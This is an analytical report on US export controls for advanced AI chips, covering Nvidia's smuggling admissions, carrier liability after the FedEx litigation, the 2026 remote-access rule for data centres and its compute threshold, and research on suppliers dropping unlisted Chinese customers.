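For some time Nvidia said it had found no evidence that anyone was diverting its chips to China. In early October 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported that US officials had pointed out gaps in the company's due diligence. On 3 December Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips to China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first acknowledgement of the smuggling, though *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he made a similar admission to House lawmakers behind closed doors two days earlier.

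Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the rules. He believed it had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections of its data centres. Huang said that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia examine certain boxes. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that the Justice Department is investigating. Huang also had a past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. He said that he had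 never given her confidential information and had not believed she was a spy.

The Megaspeed inspections can support either side. Nvidia visited, noticed something odd and stopped selling, which is what BIS asks of a seller with an unresolved red flag. But it had already sold the chips when it visited. Huang's defence also depends on what Nvidia believed, while export law can treat wilful avoidance of the facts as knowledge. So it matters a great deal what the government told Nvidia about Megaspeed, and when. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

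Nvidia now plans to appoint a compliance officer who will report to Huang and to the board, and it has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips. Unlike a single visit, location software could show that a server is still in place months later. When Nvidia first described software of this kind, in December 2025, customers could choose whether to install it. A smuggler would choose not to, so the software will help most if Nvidia makes it a condition of sale and treats missing data from a large installation as a reason to visit.

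The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, doubted that promises like these were enough. He asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### Why careful screening missed these sales

Chip sellers turn away honest customers because they have unfamiliar names, are new or have small Chinese shareholders. Yet prosecutors allege that a property company with no property deals was able to pose as a buyer of AI chips, and that thousands of servers went to a customer that could show only dummy servers in their place.

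Most screening looks for signs that smugglers can avoid and honest buyers often can't. A front company can pick a name that matches nothing on the lists and an address in a country to which chips can be exported without a licence. An honest start-up can't change being new or having a Chinese investor. Stricter name matching or ownership tests therefore increase refusals of honest buyers faster than they catch front companies. Harder questions about power supply and installed equipment would do the opposite, because an honest data centre can answer them easily.

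Sellers also have a financial incentive to refuse the wrong orders, because a large doubtful order can earn enough to outweigh the expected penalty, while a small safe one may not. Compliance staff are in a weak position when the large order belongs to someone senior. The team that counted 2,107 servers could easily have refused a stranger's order for two, but according to the government it was up against a co-founder of its own company.

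Weak enforcement makes this worse. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reports claims that smuggling cases stalled inside the Commerce Department and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. If sellers or smugglers could see this happening, they had reason to think they were unlikely to be punished, however high the maximum fine.

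Front companies that sellers turn away rarely end up in court, so the prosecutions can't show how often screening works. The failures in these cases involved large orders, where better checks cost little relative to the sale. Sending an engineer to Malaysia to switch on a random sample of servers might cost $10,000, which is about 0.03% of a $30 million order but twice the margin on the small order that the cautious seller refused. BIS could require such visits above a certain order size without giving sellers any new reason to refuse small customers.

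## Carriers and freight forwarders

Once the server maker accepts the order, the hundred servers have to get to Southeast Asia. They weigh about 130 kilograms each, or 13 tonnes in total, so the job will probably go to a freight forwarder, a firm that books space on planes and ships and handles the export papers. A box of loose chips might go by courier instead. US export rules treat both freight forwarders and couriers as forwarding agents.

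### What a carrier knows

FedEx sued the Commerce Department in 2019. In its *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Other Relief* (2019), the company said it received about 15 million packages a day, most of them already sealed. It compared the names and addresses of senders and recipients with the Entity List, but it did not know whether the contents were subject to US export rules.

FedEx could not have determined whether the rules covered a package just by opening it. If someone in Germany sends a computer to Indonesia, the rules may cover it only if controlled American parts make up enough of its value, which an inspector cannot see. The route also matters, because the rules cover a foreign camera with no American parts while it passes through FedEx's hub in Memphis, but not if it stays outside the United States. FedEx therefore refused everything addressed to a listed party, including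 goods that the party could lawfully receive.

A forwarder usually sees more paperwork:

| | Courier | Freight forwarder |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Names and addresses of sender and recipient | The same, and often the buyer's instructions |
| Declared contents | A short description, value and weight | An invoice, a packing list and often the export declaration |
| True contents | Unknown unless it opens the package | Unknown unless it opens the crates |
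| Final user | Unknown | Whoever the papers name |

Volume makes careful review expensive. Suppose a courier carries a million international parcels a day, and 0.1% of the senders and recipients trigger false alerts. At ten minutes each, the resulting 2,000 alerts take more than 300 hours to review every day. If the courier earns $5 on a parcel and ten minutes of a reviewer's time costs $6, it loses money on every parcel it reviews, even those it clears, so sending flagged parcels back is cheaper.

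### From missed matches to refused parcels

BIS had already accused FedEx of doing too little to comply with export controls. In 2011 it alleged six violations over shipments to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China, and FedEx paid $370,000. In 2017 it alleged 53 more, over aircraft parts and equipment sent to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute that had both been on the Entity List for years. BIS said FedEx knew or should have known that its software flagged a recipient only when the name exactly matched the full name on the list, so a recipient at a listed address raised no alert if its name was written differently.

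FedEx settled for $500,000, although the goods were worth only $58,091. The penalty was about $9,400 per violation, which equals the profit on almost 1,900 parcels if each earns $5. FedEx also agreed to outside audits covering fiscal years 2017 to 2020, and BIS could suspend its export privileges for a year if it failed to complete them.

The Huawei incidents happened while those audits were under way. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, FedEx diverted to the United States two packages of documents on their way from Japan to Huawei in China. FedEx's chief executive, Fred Smith, blamed an employee of 30 years who had sent them for a compliance audit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FedEx, embroiled in U.S.-China trade war, sues Trump administration* (2019). Huawei said FedEx had also tried to divert two packages from Vietnam. In June FedEx refused to carry a Huawei phone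 from Britain to the New York office of the magazine PCMag, as Fortune (2019) reported. FedEx called this a mistake too. PCMag was not on the list, and the Entity List does not restrict what Americans receive from a listed firm.

Smith said the Huawei problem amounted to three packages out of 15 million a day, according to the Inquirer's *FedEx sues US government over export rules in Huawei case*. But in July Chinese investigators said FedEx had probably held back over 100 Huawei packages bound for China, and that its explanation of an "operational error" did not fit the facts, according to CNN's *Chinese officials suspect FedEx held back over 100 Huawei packages* (2019). China was also considering putting FedEx on a new blacklist of "unreliable entities", so FedEx risked Chinese penalties if it refused a parcel as well as American penalties if it carried one.

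### FedEx's case against the Commerce Department

FedEx sued in June 2019, arguing that the export rules "essentially deputize FedEx to police the contents of the millions of packages" it carries, a task it called virtually impossible. It pointed out that other laws protect carriers. Federal drug law, for example, exempts them from some criminal provisions on transport. The export rules contain no such safe harbour, which FedEx said forced it to choose between refusing lawful business and risking penalties for its customers' violations.

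UPS declined to join FedEx's suit and said it had had no extraordinary problems with the rules. That casts doubt on the claim that compliance was impossible, but UPS did not say how many lawful parcels it refused.

The legal dispute was over whether a carrier must know about a violation to be liable for it. General Prohibition Ten applies only to a carrier that knows of a violation or avoids finding out. But a separate provision forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet" a violation, and BIS applies it in civil cases regardless of what the carrier knew. According to The Verge, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross told Fox News that carriers "cannot knowingly ship" banned items but need not know what is in every package. Yet his department later defended liability without knowledge in court.

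The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed *Federal Express Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* in 2020. FedEx had argued that the rules were too broad because its only safe option was to return everything addressed to a listed party. The judge replied that an economic regulation can be imperfect as long as it is rationally related to a legitimate aim such as national security. He also thought it reasonable to hold carriers to a higher standard than their customers, because carriers are "repeat players" with the knowledge and scale to handle the rules.

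On appeal FedEx argued only that BIS had exceeded its legal authority. Congress has exempted export controls from the usual kind of judicial review, so FedEx had to show an extreme and obvious error. The D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022) found none, for three reasons:

- **The wording of the statute.** Congress required wilfulness for criminal penalties and knowledge or intent for some other violations, but neither for civil aiding and abetting.
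- **Precedent.** In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* the same court had already accepted strict liability for "causing" a violation, a word that appears in the same list as "aid" and "abet".
- **National security.** Courts give the executive branch special deference in this area.

FedEx replied that in ordinary civil law, aiding a wrong requires knowing about it. The court found that American states disagreed about how much knowledge was necessary. It also noted that BIS considers how much the violator was to blame when it sets a penalty, and may respond to a careless mistake with a warning letter.

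The D.C. Circuit's FedEx ruling held only that strict liability is not an outrageous reading of the export statute, and the court has never held that it is the best one. In *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2024), the same court threw out a $1 million fine against Amazon, whose warehouse service foreign sellers had used to import banned meat and lime leaves. Following a 2023 Supreme Court decision, it held that aiding and abetting normally requires conscious participation. It distinguished the FedEx case partly because of the national security setting and partly because FedEx had faced a much harder test. For now, a carrier has to assume that BIS can penalise it for a package it had no reason to suspect. The provision is not limited to carriers, so BIS could in principle apply the same reading to a bank or a data centre.

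### Listing an address instead of a name

Carriers always have a delivery address, and since June 2024 BIS has used the Entity List to restrict some addresses without naming a company. BIS (2024) explained that owners can easily dissolve a shell company and form another, but they still need somewhere to receive mail and goods. They often rent an address from a corporate service provider, whose name does not appear on the export papers.

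The first eight listed addresses were all in Hong Kong, and BIS had linked them to significant shipments of sensitive goods to Russia. Anyone using one of them needs a licence for a wide range of controlled goods, and BIS refuses the licence by default. BIS added two more addresses under China and one in Turkey in August 2024, and its *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added four in November. Ripjar, which sells screening software, puts the total at about twenty.

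Addresses can be as hard to match as names. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Additional Export Restrictions to Counter Russian Aggression* (2024), two of the first eight entries differ only in their room numbers, "Room 1318-19" and "Room 1318-20". Exact matching will miss small variations, but software that ignores room numbers will flag every tenant in the building.

Sellers were not ready for the Entity List to include addresses alone. A compliance manager at Hewlett Packard told BIS that staff would have to screen every order by hand until the company had a technical solution, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Adding Only Addresses to Entity List Could Cause Screening Challenges, Industry Says* (2024). Another company did not always collect addresses at the point of sale. Couriers have less trouble because they need an address to deliver a parcel.

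### Lawful tenants

BIS estimated that the address-only entries would lead to no additional licence applications, so it apparently expected sellers either to have no lawful orders from these addresses or to drop such orders.

BIS also hopes to put pressure on the service providers. In its guidance for them, BIS warns that if it lists a provider's address, the licence requirement applies to the provider and all its customers who trade from there. This gives providers a reason to screen their clients, but an honest client may lose its suppliers because of another company at the same address.

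Tenants who share an address with a listed company can suffer even when BIS lists the company by name. The seller has to make sure that its customer is not the listed company and is not buying for it, and a courier with $5 at stake is unlikely to investigate. BIS allegedly confused the Hong Kong lock and hinge trader's address with another firm's. She told Reuters that foreign suppliers and couriers would no longer ship to her. She put her losses at more than $600,000, according to StratNews Global. She wrote to BIS, answered its questions and heard nothing more. Two former US officials said that such appeals are rare and that the authorities tend to treat them sceptically.

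Out-of-date entries can harm unrelated businesses that have since moved into a listed address. Reuters found a beauty salon, a tutoring firm and a massage parlour at addresses on the Entity List, according to The Standard's *US blacklist on China is riddled with errors, outdated details*. These businesses probably order few controlled goods, but a courier that refuses every parcel for a listed address would also refuse ordinary deliveries such as shampoo and textbooks.

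BIS also names suspect companies in "red flag" letters to exporters. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that several of the companies said they had not known the letters named them, and that a Swiss firm said it had started legal proceedings. A company cannot easily correct the mistake if it does not know why its parcels are being returned.

### Guidance and enforcement since 2023

In a joint note, five federal agencies told shipping companies, forwarders and others in the cargo trade that they "must be responsible" for assessing their own risks and running strict controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forwarders, Brokers, Others Responsible for Ensuring Sanctions Compliance, Feds Say*.

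In July 2024 BIS published guidance on diversion that also covers transport companies and forwarders and recommends looking beyond the official lists. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes one suggested source, a Trade Integrity Project database of companies that have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. A forwarder can use it to identify unlisted traders in third countries that may deserve a closer look because they have sent such goods on to Russia. The database works best for screening established traders, since a new shell company has no shipping record.

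American forwarders have paid penalties in recent cases involving sanctions rather than export controls. In July 2025 the logistics company Key Holding settled with OFAC for $608,825 over a Colombian subsidiary's shipments to Cuba. That September the Houston forwarder Fracht FWO settled for about $1.6 million after chartering a cargo plane from a Venezuelan airline whose parent was on the SDN List. These cases show that a forwarder has to screen the companies it hires as well as its customers.

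Fines are harder to collect from foreign forwarders, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes blacklists them instead. In July 2024 BIS put Mega Fast Cargo LLC on the Entity List for shipping American goods to Russia and for being evasive during official checks on end users. In September 2025 it added Smart Mail Services, which it accused of helping an Iranian transshipment network, according to Kharon. An exporter now needs a licence to send covered goods through either company.

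### Can carriers catch what sellers miss?

Couriers mostly cannot tell whether a parcel violates a technology blacklist. They can stop a package addressed to a listed name or place, but a smuggler can avoid both by renting a new mailbox. Their other checks depend on the sender's description, which a smuggler can falsify. Heavier penalties would give couriers more reason to return doubtful parcels but no better way to judge which ones break the rules.

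The chip rules depend on facts that address labels do not show. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. The forwarder carrying the trading company's servers sees a Malaysian name and address.

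The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries makes it much easier for forwarders to check shipments of advanced AI servers. A forwarder that knows it is carrying these servers to one of these countries can hold them until the exporter shows a licence or explains why it does not need one, without having to decide who the buyer really is. This should catch careless exporters, though not those who declare the servers as ordinary computers.

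Forwarders can also afford to inspect large consignments. If air freight costs $5 a kilogram, the forwarder charges $65,000 for the 13 tonnes, and an hour spent opening crates and comparing serial numbers with the invoice costs little relative to that fee. At that price, the forwarder cannot excuse a failure to inspect by citing the number of shipments it handles, as a courier can.

The most useful thing a forwarder can see is goods being shipped onward. If crates from California reach Malaysia and leave for Hong Kong a week later, whoever books the second flight has evidence of the re-export that the seller and its bank lack. But the buyer can hire a different forwarder for that flight, and may pick one that asks no questions. In an article published in The Vibes, Reuters reported evidence that networks of forwarders and shipping agents were helping some listed firms trade in restricted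 goods. Because no single carrier is sure to handle both shipments, customs officials or BIS would have to collect and compare serial numbers from both to detect re-exports reliably.

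## Cloud and data-centre operators

Suppose the trading company is a genuine business. It installs all hundred servers in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and keeps them there. It rents them to an AI company in Hangzhou, whose engineers log in over the internet. An inspector would find every server at the location listed in the export papers, yet the Chinese company has the computing power that export controls are meant to deny it. Until 19 November 2026, American rules generally allowed this.

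### Why renting was not exporting

Export controls apply to goods, software and technical know-how sent abroad. A customer who rents a server receives none of these, but sends in code and data and gets back the results. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over the cloud fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

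The opinion mattered much more after October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Later rules extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the Hangzhou company could not buy servers for its own data centre in Johor. It could still rent identical ones from someone else. Chinese companies reportedly did this across the region, as *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes.

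### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, find each customer's beneficial owner and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

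The proposal would mainly have given the government information. The Hangzhou company could have kept renting unless Commerce took further action against it. An independent Malaysian operator would have had no duties under it, and trade groups objected that foreign customers would move to such operators. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the order on which the duty to report AI training was based.

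In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement that covered foreign operators. It warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that an operator would use their chips to train AI models for a Chinese company and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Operators might also need a licence to knowingly use chips they already had for such training. But operators rarely know what a customer will do with a finished model, and training an ordinary commercial chatbot remained legal.

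The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control remote use directly. BIS instead based its November rule on a 2018 export control law, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) More may follow, since lawmakers want to add export control measures to the annual defence bill, according to Wen (2026) in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*.

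### What section 744.24 requires

The new rule controls chip exports according to who will use the computing power, but it still does not treat renting that power as exporting. Under section 744.24, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Johnson puts the number of embargoed countries at more than 20. BIS considers each application on its merits.

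The exporter violates this section only if it has this knowledge when it makes the sale. If it had no reason to expect Chinese tenants, it hasn't committed a violation if some arrive a year later. This standard is more lenient than the strict liability for shipping to an Entity List party, though wilful avoidance still counts as knowledge.

The headquarters test is simpler than a 50% rule because nobody has to add up ownership stakes. The section doesn't cover a Singaporean company with a 30% Chinese shareholder and no Chinese parent, but it would presumably cover Volvo Cars, because its majority owner, Geely, is based in Hangzhou.

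After delivery, the duty to obtain a licence passes to whoever controls the chips. The export rules treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nothing moves. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies whether or not the person holding the chips took part in the original sale. The trading company would therefore need a licence before it began supplying the Hangzhou company above the threshold. An American cloud company in Johor would also need one, because the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts it only from the separate, country-based requirement for shipments to Malaysia.

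Operators that were already providing this much computing power before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of chips could be worse than a fine for an operator that plans to expand, though one that already has all the chips it wants has less to fear. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements "contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion may worry that applying for a licence will draw attention to what it did before.

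The section exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos or products to show a user. It also seems to leave out chips in a data centre in Virginia, because nobody has exported them. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

### Converting the threshold into chips

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. If the chip can process numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

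Nvidia's specification for the H100 (the SXM version, used in large servers) gives 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the speed. TPP ignores the shortcut, so the relevant speed is 989.5:

TPP of one H100 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

Exceeding the threshold therefore requires 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. If the trading company's hundred servers contain H100s, their combined TPP is 12,665,600, which is just over the threshold. The company could rent 94 of them to the Hangzhou company without a licence under this section. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, exceeding the threshold requires 334 chips, or 42 servers.

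These are small numbers for the industry. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about a megawatt before cooling, so Chinese customers would cross the threshold by using about 1% of the power in a 100-megawatt data centre. The servers would cost about $28 million at the price in the original order. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, more than 400 times as much, between Nvidia and Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company whose data centres Nvidia inspected.

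A set of 757 H100s is also small for training a leading model. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large model it released in 2024. At 40% of their maximum speed, which is typical of large training runs, the 757 chips would need about four years to do the same. They would be enough to train small models, or to run a finished one for many users.

TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer with 700 H100s for two years gets almost 17 times as much computation as one with 1,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

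### Adding up customers and sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose an operator runs six linked sites, and Chinese customers use 200 H100s at each. Together the chips have a TPP of about 19 million, so the operator needs a licence. If it ran the sites independently, each would have a TPP of only about 3.2 million.

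Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This might let an operator keep customers it would otherwise have to drop. The customers would have as many chips as before, but would find it harder to train one model on all of them.

It is less clear how to count unrelated customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A cautious operator will add together the computing power used by all its Chinese customers. If ten Chinese start-ups use 50 H100s each, it will turn away an eleventh that wants 300, although none of them comes near the threshold alone. It may also save its allowance for the customers who pay most. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way customers' use is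 added up to be key issues in the public comments.

### What an operator can see

Operators differ in how much they know. A landlord rents out space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers. A cloud provider owns the servers and rents them out by the hour.

| | Landlord | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the account and who pays | The tenant company and its bank | The account holder, its bank or card, and the internet addresses it logs in from |
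| How many chips the customer uses | An estimate from the racks and power | An exact count, hour by hour |
| Patterns of use | Total power and network traffic | How busy each chip is and how much data passes between chips |
| What model the customer is training | Unknown | Usually unknown, because the code and data are private |
| A reseller's customers | Unknown | Unknown |

A cloud provider has two advantages over the other gatekeepers. Its billing system already counts what the rule limits, so it can cap its Chinese customers at 757 H100s. It can also correct a mistake by closing an account the same day it learns the truth about a customer, whereas a chip seller can't get the servers back after delivery.

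The provider still has to know which customers are Chinese. The Hangzhou company could open an account through a shell company in Singapore and hide its location with a virtual private network. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, for a total of 3,500, and no operator would have reason to apply for a licence. Training one large model across five such sites would be slow and difficult, but a company can easily divide the work of running a finished model. Only someone with access to all five operators' customer records could add up the chips. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers keep such records, but the November rule does not create a shared record.

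Resellers cause a similar problem. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). A data-centre operator in YTL's position has a Malaysian tenant with a Singaporean parent, and has to ask that tenant for its customer list to find Alibaba. Because the rule also covers indirect access, the operator has a good reason to refuse a reseller that won't answer.

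The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to check. An operator can often tell training from answering users' questions, because training a large language model usually keeps hundreds of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while the load from answering questions rises and falls during the day. But social media companies also train their recommender systems, so the operator may have little more than the customer's statement about which kind of model is being trained.

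### Early reactions in Malaysia

Lenders began to pull back before BIS published the rule. In August, *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) had reported that Washington might restrict remote use. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that by 13 November, banking executives were saying that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. This resembles the anticipation of stricter rules that Verdier describes, although the chip-smuggling investigation may also have worried lenders.

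A property consultant told Mustaffa that investors had become "more selective" but had not withdrawn. Projects that depend on Chinese customers, or lack a clear way to comply, could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity already signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen". He said operators may have reserved half of their contracted electricity for Chinese clients. His worst case would therefore require operators to lose almost all of those clients, even though the rule exempts recommender systems, allows small customers and offers licences.

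These are predictions made within days of the rule by people in finance, property and construction. They show that money for new projects is harder to get, but not how many existing customers operators have dropped.

The Malaysian government has a lot of investment at stake. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of what it approved in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa reports. On 18 November the trade minister said that operators should comply with the American restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

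The government went further on 24 November, after BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Tan reports that Malaysia's investment agency will advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. Mustaffa counted three of the companies as listed under Malaysia, but the trade ministry recognised only two and said the third, PT Megaspeed International, did not operate in Malaysia.

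### Which refusals the rule requires

Here is how section 744.24 applies to six requests for H100s. The operator has no other Chinese customers and no licence:

| Customer and request | Must the operator refuse? |
|---|---|
| The Hangzhou AI company wants 800 chips | Yes |
| The Hangzhou AI company wants 500 chips | No, because this is below the threshold |
| A Chinese online retailer wants 2,000 chips to recommend products | No, because the use is exempt |
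| A Singaporean start-up with an 8% Chinese shareholder and no Chinese parent wants 2,000 chips for itself | No |
| A Chinese engineer's own company, based in Singapore, wants 2,000 chips for itself | No, because the test is the company's headquarters, not the owner's nationality |
| A reseller wants 2,000 chips and will not name its customers | Not automatically, but accepting could count as wilful avoidance of the facts |

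An operator that drops all its Chinese customers is overcomplying in the second and third cases. One that also avoids anyone with a Chinese investor or founder is overcomplying in the fourth and fifth. The second case is the easiest to fix, because the operator only has to count chips. The third may be the hardest, because the operator can't easily verify what the retailer is training and could lose its future chip supply if it decides wrongly. BIS could reduce these refusals by saying what evidence it will accept that a customer is training a recommender system.

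Malaysia's advice about Megaspeed also goes further than the Entity List requires. A listing alone does not prohibit a landlord from renting floor space or selling electricity to the listed company, though General Prohibition Ten can apply if the landlord knows that the chips were exported illegally. Malaysian operators will probably follow the advice anyway, because a steady supply of American chips is worth much more to them than seven tenants.

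## Lawful trade and research lost around technology blacklists

When BIS lists a Chinese company, its American suppliers also cut back on unlisted Chinese customers. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), estimates the size of this effect.

### Suppliers with and without a listed customer

Suppose the server maker had sold directly to the Chinese computing firm before BIS listed it, and also sells to ten other Chinese companies. After the listing, the server maker needs a licence to supply that firm, but the law on selling to the other ten has not changed. The study examines what suppliers in this position did next.

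The researchers collected the names of 732 Chinese entities that BIS had put on the Entity List, the Military End-User List or the Unverified List. Of these, 497 were companies and 235 were universities and other institutions. They looked for the entities in FactSet Revere, a commercial database that uses company filings, websites and news reports to record when supplier-customer relationships begin and end. Only 92 of the 732 had suppliers in the data. The results therefore cover listed firms prominent enough for suppliers or journalists to mention, and provide little evidence about small front companies.

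Each affected supplier was compared with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but did not have a listed customer. The comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after it. Tariffs or a slowdown in China should have hurt both groups, so a gap that opens after the listing probably comes from the listing. The comparison firms had no listed customers to lose, so the researchers ran the analysis twice, once with all Chinese customers and once without the listed ones:

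| After a customer's listing | Change relative to similar suppliers |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with any Chinese customer | Up 77–101% |
| Relationships ended with unlisted Chinese customers | Up 45–75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | Down 38–41% |
| Total number of customers | Down about 13% |
| Number of American customers | No significant change |

These percentages come from the coefficients in the paper's tables, and some differ from the figures the researchers quote. In the paper's text, they report a 50–75% rise in ended relationships, which matches two of their three estimates for unlisted customers. In *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary for the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics, they apply the same range to all customers in the listed firm's country.

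Both versions also report a 60–68% fall in new relationships, which seems to be a slip. In this kind of model, a coefficient *c* means a change of e^c − 1. One coefficient for new customers is −0.523, and e^−0.523 − 1 = −0.41, a fall of 41%. Without the minus sign, the formula gives a rise of 69%.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Two of the three estimates for unlisted customers are significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The third, which compares suppliers with similar numbers of customers, has a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to almost 200%.

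The percentages also exaggerate the importance of dropped customers, because most of the lost relationships were ones that never started. Over the whole period, an affected supplier ended about 0.5 relationships a year with unlisted Chinese customers and began 1.2 with new Chinese ones. If half of that period came after the listing, the supplier dropped roughly one extra unlisted customer every four or five years. Over five years, it also failed to take on about three new Chinese customers.

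### Who bore the cost

In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% more than market movements would predict. This excess loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion for all 156 with share-price data. Affected suppliers' revenue later fell by 8–9% and their employment by almost 7%, relative to similar firms. Banks cut their term loans to these suppliers by almost half. Investment did not fall significantly.

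The $130 billion includes sales that had become illegal, so it does not measure the cost of overcompliance alone. About a third of the listed entities were on the Unverified List, which does not ban sales, and some Entity List entries cover only certain goods. Some of the ended relationships that Crosignani and colleagues treat as the intended effect of the controls may therefore have been lawful business.

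Listed firms replaced much of what they lost. Compared with other Chinese firms, they ended 70–76% more relationships with American suppliers and began 49–60% more with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Revenue rose by 14–17% at their existing suppliers in countries allied with the United States. For example, Chinese firms for years bought chipmaking machines that American rules did not yet stop the Dutch company ASML from selling. These figures count suppliers and revenue, so they don't show whether the replacements were as good. An unlisted customer that loses its American supplier can presumably find a new one at least as easily as a listed firm can. If so, the refusal loses the supplier a sale and denies China very little.

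### Caution, prudence or politics?

Crosignani and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of unlisted customers. Suppliers may have feared that these customers would resell goods to the listed firm, which could make the suppliers liable. Or the listing may have been a "wake-up call" that made suppliers expect more controls.

Either motive can lead to overcompliance, but some of these refusals were probably sensible. When a firm is listed, its suppliers know that it wants products like theirs and now needs someone else to buy them on its behalf. An order from an unfamiliar Chinese distributor a month later therefore deserves more suspicion than it would have before the listing.

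Other explanations don't involve overcompliance. The chip controls of October 2022, near the end of the study's data, applied to unlisted Chinese buyers too, so some of the later refusals may have been compulsory. Chinese customers may also have left first, since a company that sees a competitor suddenly lose its American chips has good reason to find a supplier elsewhere. Because the database relies largely on public statements, a supplier that merely stopped mentioning its Chinese customers could also appear to have dropped them.

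Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| If the main reason was | Suppliers would mostly lose |
|---|---|
| Fear of resale to the listed firm | Distributors and companies linked to the listed firm, for goods that the rules cover |
| Expectation of more listings | Companies in the listed firm's line of business, even with no link to it |
| The cost of checking Chinese customers | Small customers, even for goods that need no licence |
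| Customers choosing to leave | Companies that had already begun buying from a non-American rival |

FactSet Revere data cannot show whether suppliers mainly dropped risky customers or stopped selling harmless goods to everyone, because the database does not record what goods changed hands or who ended the relationship. Export declarations, which name the recipient and describe the goods, would show this if combined with ownership records and licence applications. Suppliers' own files would show whether anyone had questioned the customer before sales ended.

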